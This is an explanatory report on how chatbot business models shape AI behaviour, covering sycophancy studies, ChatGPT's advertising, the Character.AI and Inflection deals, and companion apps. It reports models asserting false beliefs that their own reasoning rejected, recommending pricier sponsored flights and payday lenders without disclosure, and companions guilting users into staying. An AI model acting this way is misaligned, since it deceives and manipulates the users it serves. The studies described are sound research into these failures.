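More than a year after the April 2025 update, labs' models still give in to persistent users. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one model to play a user who is confidently wrong and adapts each argument to the previous reply. The conversation ends when the model under test asserts the false belief as its own view, or after 25 turns. Each model was tested in 100 conversations where the user defended a factual error and 100 where the user defended a stereotype about a group of people.

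| Share of conversations in which the model gave in | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn results are the better guide to ordinary use. In 2% to 8% of the conversations counted in the factual scores, the model got the answer wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time.

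Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model gave in to the user and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these replies, the reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, even though its reasoning had identified this as a lie. This looks like the result of training that rewards agreement, and more knowledge would not fix it.

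### Whether subscriptions are to blame

Subscribers decide every month whether to keep paying, and they can judge whether they liked an answer more easily than whether it was right. Extra messages cost a provider very little compared with what a renewal brings in. If people are more willing to return to a model that approves of them, as the experiments suggest, some flattery could easily bring in more than it costs. OpenAI launched the version that brought people back more often, restored GPT-4o when paying customers complained, and made its successors warmer.

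Heavy use costs a flat-fee provider money. That does not remove the incentive, but it should make the provider prefer a model that pleases people quickly. HH was not such a model, because it did too much to keep conversations going.

Business customers, who now provide most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, should push labs towards accuracy, since a company that acts on a wrong answer suffers the consequences. But the employees who use a chatbot rarely pay for it themselves, and they may like agreement as much as anyone. Claude Sonnet 5 still accepted a false claim within five turns in about four in ten conversations. Either business customers don't penalise sycophancy very much, or labs don't yet know how to remove it.

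The best argument against blaming subscriptions is that sycophancy appeared before them. Anthropic had a test for it in 2022, before ChatGPT had a paid plan. By 2023, researchers had found that people comparing answers sometimes prefer the one that agrees with them, even when it is less truthful. A lab that trains on such comparisons will therefore teach its model some sycophancy, whether or not it sells anything. Olmo 3, a small open-weight model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also gave in to factual errors in about 90% of Tang and colleagues' conversations. The comparison is imperfect, because Olmo could see only the last ten turns and had often started with a wrong answer.

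Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, and a developer usually earns nothing when someone else runs its open-weight model. But some open-weight developers train their models on the output of commercial chatbots, and those models could learn flattery from it.

Klem and Peters came closest to separating the explanations. They described the same personal conflicts to four companies' models through both the consumer app and the interface that software developers pay for by the token. They looked for four behaviours, including softening deserved criticism and siding with the person asking.

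| Share of responses that were sycophantic | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (5.3) | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek (V4 Flash) | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For the three American companies, the consumer app was clearly more sycophantic than the developer version, as the subscription theory predicts. But the developer versions were still 71% to 82% as sycophantic as the apps, so most of the sycophancy was present without the consumer app. The gap was about the same for Claude as for ChatGPT, although Anthropic depends much less on consumers. DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic than its developer version. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps caused the differences, and a company might add friendlier instructions to a consumer product simply because its users are not programmers.

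Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues that scored the intensity of flattery in long conversations. ChatGPT scored 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5, and developers saw a similar fall. OpenAI was selling subscriptions throughout, so the audit suggests that training has a large effect even when the business model stays the same.

The evidence suggests that training on human approval is the main source of sycophancy. Revenue seems more likely to affect how much sycophancy a lab tolerates than to cause it, particularly when a more candid version is less popular. Pressure to show investors user growth could have the same effect, even if the product earns nothing from most of its users.

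### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A lab could train four copies of one model that differ only in the reward signal: experts' accuracy checks, paid raters' preferences, customers' thumbs-up ratings, or whether customers came back. If the copy trained on paid raters' preferences turned out as sycophantic as the two trained on customers' behaviour, using that behaviour in training would add little to the problem.

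To find out whether flattery makes money, the lab would also need to give randomly chosen subscribers a more candid model for several months and count cancellations. If no more of them left than usual, fear of losing subscribers would be a weak justification for sycophancy. A large rise in cancellations would show that the commercial incentive was real, even if ordinary preference training had created the behaviour.

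Researchers outside Anthropic could ask the same model the same questions through the flat-fee Claude Pro plan and the usage-billed enterprise plan. A consistent difference in the answers would suggest that Anthropic adjusts Claude's behaviour to the customer, though the researchers would still have to rule out the effect of instructions that organisations add. Finding no difference would prove less, because a lab may train one model to please its subscribers and then sell it to everyone.

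OpenAI's internal launch records would be more revealing still, because they could show every release in which popularity and candour conflicted and which version the company chose. The choice of HH is only one such case, and it became public only because the update failed so visibly. A full list would show how often OpenAI put commercial considerations first. The company has not published one, but it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, and those cases could bring some of the records into court.

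## Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT carried no advertising when GPT-4o began flattering its users. At Harvard in May 2024, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". By June 2025 he had softened his position and said on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against advertising, although he thought that changing ChatGPT's answers for money would destroy users' trust.

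OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, a post by Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business and had earlier run the Facebook app. The first advertisements appeared in the United States on 9 February. Someone who asked for recipe ideas might see an advertisement for grocery delivery after the answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

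Within six weeks, advertising was reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year (cited in Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). The annual rate reached $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In early December, Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). These run rates are unaudited, and the $3 billion figure scales up some of the busiest shopping days of the year, so $2 billion is the safer guide to annual revenue.

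### Who sees the advertisements and how OpenAI chooses them

ChatGPT shows ads to people on the Free plan and the $8 Go plan, and to some who use it without logging in. Plus and higher plans have no ads. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that OpenAI revises as its rules change, the company also doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to under-18s. It estimates age from what users report and from a prediction based on their habits and topics.

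Ads in ChatGPT usually appear in a labelled box below an answer. A custom language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and an auction then picks the advertiser, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. OpenAI says the ranking combines relevance with advertisers' bids but gives no formula.

Auctions for pay-per-click ads commonly rank each ad by its bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose one shop bids $2 a click and 1% of users would click its ad, while another bids $1 and 4% would click. The first ad would earn 2 cents on average each time it is shown and the second would earn 4 cents, so the lower bidder wins because its ad suits the conversation better. A system like this earns more when it can better predict what each user will click.

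By default, OpenAI can use the current conversation and the user's general location and language to choose advertisements. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memories of the user, and the advertisements they have clicked or hidden. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, unless a user chooses to message them through an advertisement.

Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers can avoid advertisements only by paying for Plus or by returning to the free plan and accepting those limits.

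### The rules in January and October

In its January principles, OpenAI promised that advertising would not influence answers, that it would never sell conversations to advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Those promises were still in place in late October, but several narrower limits had changed.

| | January 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in US adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users in more than 80 countries, and some logged-out users |
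| Position | Below answers | Below answers, with a test during image generation |
| Basis for selection | Current conversation at first, with personalisation planned | Current conversation, advertisers' targeting choices and, depending on settings, past chats and memory |
| Topics that exclude advertisements | "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics" |
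| Sensitive industries | No separate rule | Some health and financial advertisers allowed, political advertising banned |

Most of these changes are to be expected as a test becomes a business, but the change to the excluded topics is more significant. OpenAI removed the word "regulated" and changed "health" to "personal health", which seems to allow advertisements beside general questions about vitamins or mortgages. It made this change as it opened the platform to some of the companies that would want to advertise there.

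OpenAI also collects more information about what people do after clicking an ad. Advertisers can install a "pixel", code on their own website that reports visits and purchases. They can also target "custom audiences", usually lists of people they already know. In August the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them.

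### How much of the gap advertising closes

Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, and many live in countries where even $8 a month is a lot of money. Of OpenAI's main sources of revenue, only advertising can earn anything from these users while they stay on the free plan. The company also needs growth. Its total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed in two months, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

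PitchBook estimates the cost of serving 910 million free users at $2.9 billion a year, or about $3.20 each. At that rate, serving ChatGPT's current free users, who number roughly 1.1 billion, would cost $3.5 billion a year. The table compares advertising revenue with that cost and with the $45 billion in cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

| Advertising run rate | Share of total run rate | Share of free-service cost | Relative to 2026 cash burn |
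|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (August) | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| $2 billion (before the holidays) | 4% | 57% | 4% |
| $3 billion (after Cyber Monday) | 6% | 86% | 7% |

Advertising may therefore soon pay for the computing that free users consume, though it has its own costs, such as sales staff. It reduces the company's total losses very little. If advertising revenue grew steadily between the announced figures, it will come to a little under $1 billion in 2026. The $45 billion forecast presumably already counts that income, so without advertising OpenAI would burn about $46 billion.

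To raise $45 billion a year from 1.1 billion free users, OpenAI would need about $41 from each of them, compared with less than $3 at the current pace. Meta exceeded that figure in 2025, when its nearly $200 billion in advertising revenue came to about $56 for each person who used its apps daily. But Meta spent nearly two decades building that business, and its users scroll past many advertisements in one sitting.

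The number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Whether they keep paying depends on results, and some advertising agencies complained in August that they were not seeing any, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI pointed to an online shop whose sales were three times its advertising spending. At that rate, a shop that keeps less than a third of each sale after paying for the goods would lose money.

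### Hitzig's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI as a researcher for two years, resigned as the test began and explained the decision in a New York Times essay. Hitzig wrote that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, troubled relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. Advertising that draws on these conversations, Hitzig warned, could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Hitzig did not object to all advertising and accepted that AI is expensive to run.

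Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but worried that later ones would not. A company that depends on advertising revenue has a strong reason to loosen any rule that limits that revenue. Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but it gradually weakened both commitments.

OpenAI could also follow every rule and still let advertising shape its product. The rules stop advertisers from altering an answer, but OpenAI decides which model to release. A model that asks about a user's budget and tastes gives the advertising system more information for choosing advertisements, and a model that keeps people talking creates more answers to put advertisements under. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent covers only part of this. It made a similar statement in August 2025, and two months later a staff memo set a goal of increasing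 daily users by 5%, even though free users brought in no advertising revenue then.

The first of OpenAI's two main replies is that advertising pays for access, and that without it free users would have fewer messages and weaker tools. Users who choose the free plan without advertisements do get less, which illustrates this trade.

The second is that trust is worth more to the company than any one sale. OpenAI says it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue, and it runs advertising on systems separate from the chat model. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer. A March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no effect on the company's measures of trust and few dismissals of advertisements. The update gave no figures, and dismissals may be few because people do not notice the advertisements.

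Hitzig suggested alternatives to advertising, including using profits from business customers to pay for free use. A subsidy of $3.5 billion a year would take about 7% of OpenAI's revenue. An established software company could afford that, but OpenAI has no profits to redirect, so its investors would have to pay.

### Experiments on advertising inside answers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Participants who noticed nothing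 scored zero for detection.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

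Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, and the difference from the search page was not statistically significant. Persuasion more than doubled the rate. Labels and a warning lowered it by less than six percentage points, which was also not significant.

None of these conditions matches ChatGPT's current design, which places advertisements below answers that the model wrote without seeing them. The neutral chatbot is probably the closest. If so, keeping advertisements separate from answers protects users far more than labeling them does, and a company that kept only the labels would remove most of the protection.

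The choice mattered little to the participants, since the book was free and the sponsored titles were no worse than the others. Similar shares of each group kept the book when offered $1 instead. About 5% of those in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money after learning about the promotion. People might resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage, but a bad choice would also harm them more.

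An earlier experiment also found that people have trouble noticing advertising in chatbot answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used chatbots with no advertising, labelled advertising or unlabelled advertising. Many did not notice the advertising and rated the unlabelled version's answers higher, but called the practice manipulative once they learned of it. Inserting advertisements lowered the model's scores by about 2% on some standard tests, so users would not detect the advertising from a drop in quality. People also dislike the idea before they experience it. Of 48 people surveyed in April 2025 for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called such advertisements unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

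*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would serve a sponsor at the user's expense. The study gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much.

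Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-5.1 suggested a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Claude, which had favoured users most in the first test, did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the recommendations that the researchers checked for disclosure.

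Maier and colleagues repeated the work on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In a harsher test, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials.

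Users in the flight test could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the open-weight models' rate from 47% to 1% and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. But few people would think to ask, and a comparison of lenders would not help someone who should avoid payday loans altogether.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space, and the sponsored rate was 4.7%. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight only 45% of the time, compared with roughly 70% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had retrained it in between. Models also learn to follow the instructions of the business that deploys them, so these tests partly measure how well they follow instructions. The results are just as relevant to advertising, because a company that wanted its chatbot to sell would give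 it such instructions.

OpenAI says it does not make ChatGPT favor advertisers. Outsiders could check by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts with ads on and off, and counting how often the answers name current advertisers. A difference would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim, but finding none would leave open the possibility that OpenAI had trained the same bias into the model for everyone.

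The book experiment also allows a rough estimate of what OpenAI would gain by dropping the separation. Persuasion made sponsored choices 2.3 times as common as neutral placement did. If advertising revenue, now running at $3 billion a year, rose by the same factor, OpenAI would gain about $3.8 billion a year. Losing 8% of its other revenue to the resulting distrust would cancel that gain, so OpenAI's argument about trust makes commercial sense at present. The argument would be weaker if few users noticed the steering, or if advertising became a much larger share of revenue.

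### What OpenAI's rivals have chosen

In February 2026, just before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements or sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It also mocked chatbot advertising in Super Bowl commercials. Much like Hitzig, Anthropic argued that conversations with an assistant are often personal and that advertising would reward the company for keeping people talking. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing its policy, and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

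Google was already showing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. Google executives publicly denied plans for ads in the Gemini app twice within two months, first in December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for free and Go users*. Google's search business can pay for Gemini, so the company can wait to see how ChatGPT's users react to ads.

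Microsoft has placed advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can earn Meta money without containing any advertising. In August 2025, Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions to users. This would put paid promotion inside the answer, where Salvi and colleagues found that promotion works best and labels do little to weaken it.

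## Character.AI and Inflection: consumer chatbots that gave up frontier training

Character.AI sold subscriptions and later advertising, but even in its best month it earned less than it usually spent on computing. Inflection gave its chatbot away. Both companies trained their own large models and attracted devoted users. In 2024, each lost its founders to a much richer company and stopped trying to build frontier models.

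### Long conversations and little revenue

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Its chatbot, Pi, offered friendly conversation and emotional support. In 2023 investors put $1.3 billion into the company at a $4 billion valuation, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Inflection planned to build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then among the best for training.

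In March 2024 Inflection said Pi had six million monthly users and that an average conversation lasted 33 minutes. Based on that user count, the company had raised more than $200 per monthly user, and it charged them nothing. The technology blog om.co (2024) described the market's interest in Inflection's model as marginal.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its users talk to "characters", such as a friend, a film villain or a romantic partner, and other users created most of them. In March 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. The company had no revenue at the time, as Harrison Dupré notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

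About 20 million people used Character.AI each month in 2024, most of them aged 13 to 25, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Capital Brief. According to *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), they spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, but only about 139,000 paid for a subscription. At $9.99 each, those subscriptions would bring in about $1.4 million a month.

Character.AI's last chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the company's revenue and computing costs in a court declaration. 404 Media reported the figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes them. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and was sometimes below $1 million. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, or $166 million for the year, which is more than the company had raised in its 2023 funding round.

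### The two deals

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Two days later, The Information reported that Microsoft would also pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Google made a similar agreement with Character.AI in August.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $650 million | $2.7 billion |
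| What it covered | $620 million for a non-exclusive licence, about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring | A non-exclusive licence and the purchase of investors' shares |
| Staff hired | Most of 70, including two founders | About 30 of 130, including both founders |
| Investors received | $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested | $88 a share, about 2.5 times the price in the last funding round |
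| What the company stopped doing | Competing to build leading models | Developing its own models |

The Character.AI staffing and share-price figures come from *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, another DeepLearning.AI summary.

Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection, wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome". It was a modest one for a company that investors had valued at $4 billion a year earlier. Even at $1.10 on the dollar, repaying the whole $1.3 billion round would have taken $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Inflection also used its remaining cash to repay investors, and *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reports that the fee went to Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors", so perhaps not everyone was repaid. Either way, Inflection probably gave up well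 before its money ran out.

At Character.AI, the employees who stayed became the owners. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, called this "maybe unheard of in Silicon Valley", according to EM360Tech. He also said the deal left enough money for 18 months. People could still use both chatbots after those who had built the models left.

Character.AI turned to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and adapted them for its characters. The Decoder reports that Inflection became an "AI studio" that helps other companies train and adapt models. Inflection also tried to pass on some of its computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Verdict. Much less is known about Inflection's later business than about Character.AI's, but it has not produced any of the leading models of 2026.

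### Why the buyers did not buy the companies

A buyer that hires a company's staff and licenses its technology can put the researchers to work within days and leave the rest of the business behind. The licence lets the buyer use what they built at their old company. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer gets the whole company, including its debts and lawsuits, and may have to wait months for competition authorities to approve the deal. The licence fee gives investors a reason to agree; in a bankruptcy, creditors are paid first and shareholders often get nothing.

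Investors are in a weak position to refuse, because a lab's most valuable employees can resign. Without them, investors would own a model that rivals might overtake within months. Google's deal suggests how much one researcher can be worth. Google made it mainly to rehire Shazeer, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Shibu's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, and Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. He has since left Google for OpenAI.

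Dataconomy (2024) calls such a deal a "reverse acqui-hire" and describes it as a way around regulators. Within days of the Inflection deal, Bloomberg reported that some legal and industry experts were raising antitrust questions.

European authorities found that merger law could apply to the Inflection deal despite its unusual form. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business, because it had taken on Inflection's team and know-how. The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the deal a merger but could not review it, because Inflection had done too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its review after a court limited its power to examine deals below the usual size thresholds.

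The U.S. Federal Trade Commission reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review, and the Justice Department reportedly asked the same about Google's deal with Character.AI. No authority blocked either deal.

The British decision shows why competition law does little to keep a struggling lab independent. Regulators ask whether a deal removes a serious competitor, and a lab becomes less likely to be one when it can't pay for its next model.

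Companies had made at least six such deals by August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and the startups left behind often struggled to survive. In one deal, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding software startup Windsurf and hired its top executives. Another startup, Cognition, then bought what remained of Windsurf.

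### Character.AI without its own models

After Character.AI gave up frontier training, it no longer had to pay for a new large model every year, and it could use other developers' models for free. Its later history is therefore a useful test of whether a chatbot company can become profitable this way.

Character.AI's computing bill fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, partly because of cheaper chips. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, an annual rate of $64 million. That was more than the $50 million the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025, but it still didn't cover the computing bill.

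At least $2.5 million of Character.AI's revenue in its best month must have come from advertising and purchases, because subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. At that rate, advertising and purchases would bring in about $1.50 a year from each of its 20 million users. OpenAI earns somewhat more from advertising per free user, and Meta earns far more.

Subscriptions could have paid for Character.AI's service if more people had bought them. At $9.99 a month, the company needed about 700,000 subscribers, or 3.5% of its monthly users, to cover its 2026 computing bill, and about 950,000, or 4.7%, to cover salaries as well. About 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribed, so these targets were not absurd. But Character.AI's users were younger, and many probably had no money of their own to spend on a chatbot. They also used it mainly for fun, so their employers would not pay for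 it.

By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Computing and salaries together cost $9.5 million a month, so even at peak revenue and with no other costs, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month.

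Koebler treats the bankruptcy as an early sign that the AI bubble is bursting, and argues that other AI companies face the same costs but can raise more money. The comparison with the leading labs is weaker than Koebler suggests, because OpenAI earns a margin on serving its customers, while Character.AI spent more on computing than it received from users. Attracting more of the same users would have increased Character.AI's losses.

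People do pay for AI companions, despite Character.AI's failure. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Even at its peak rate, Character.AI would have earned only about $16 million a quarter, including revenue from its website.

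### The bankruptcy sale

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. According to 杨, none of the 28 potential buyers it had approached or heard from wanted the whole company.

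CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company stop using its characters without permission. Disney also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and about 65 of its staff, leaving the company with a little over 20. Disney paid less than 1% of what Google had paid in a similar hiring-and-licensing deal two years before.

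On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bids and Disney's payment together come to about 2% of the company's $2.5 billion valuation in the Google deal. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so the shares employees received in 2024 are probably worth little or nothing.

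The buyer also gets users' accounts and chat histories. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block a sale, and they say 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The bidder had been incorporated one day before its offer was put forward, and a judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

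Character.AI says the new owner will run the service rather than sell the data, and that the sale excludes accounts held by under-18s. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Even if it approves them with strict conditions, millions of people will have learned that a failed business held their private conversations as assets.

### Harm to minors

The long, intimate conversations that made Character.AI popular also led to its most serious lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, resulted from a deep attachment to the app's chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. Employees had worried about the product's effect on children before the Google deal, according to The Information's *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*.

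A federal judge let Garcia's case continue in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The settlements mean that no court decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Buying a licence instead of the company did not keep Google out of the litigation.

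Kentucky filed its own case that month. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual content.

By then the company had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. It announced the change in October 2025, first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and removed their access by 25 November. They could still use other tools, such as one for making interactive stories. Character.AI said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

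The ban probably cost Character.AI less than it would have cost an established advertising business, because few teenagers were likely to be subscribers and each hour of free chat used computing power. But teenagers could see advertisements, and some would have become paying users as adults. The company gave them up while trying to increase its revenue, which suggests that lawsuits and regulators can overcome a commercial interest in engagement, at least once the harm is public.

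### What companion apps say when users leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Character.AI's co-founder) and colleagues studied how companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep people talking. They tested six apps, including Character.AI and Replika, by having a GPT model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and checked them for manipulation.

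Some companions said the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would be hurt. Others asked questions to prompt a reply, ignored the goodbye, or role-played holding the user back. Companions that appealed to curiosity often mentioned something the user would miss, such as a new selfie.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
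| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37% without Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Its result shows that a companion can let people go.

The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much after a manipulative farewell as after a neutral one. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The multiple makes the effect sound larger than it is, because most people leave after an ordinary goodbye, so even a few extra messages produce a large ratio.

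In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. These tactics seem unwise for an app that charges a flat fee, because they put renewals at risk. They make more sense for an app that sells advertising or wants to show investors long sessions. Character.AI was doing both by the time the study appeared.

The study can't show whether any company intended these replies. A model might learn them from romantic fiction, from characters that users wrote to be clingy, or from the kind of training on user approval that made GPT-4o flatter people. Whatever the origin, a company that measures session length would have little reason to look for the problem.

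Character.AI told Wired in 2025 that it could not comment on the study because it had not reviewed it. Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not reply to Wired.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

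California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide and disclosure. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

These laws deal with deception and acute danger, and they affect the commercial incentive only slightly. The average Character.AI user spends 75 minutes a day on the service and so would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. An early version of the California bill would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law specifically bans replies that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

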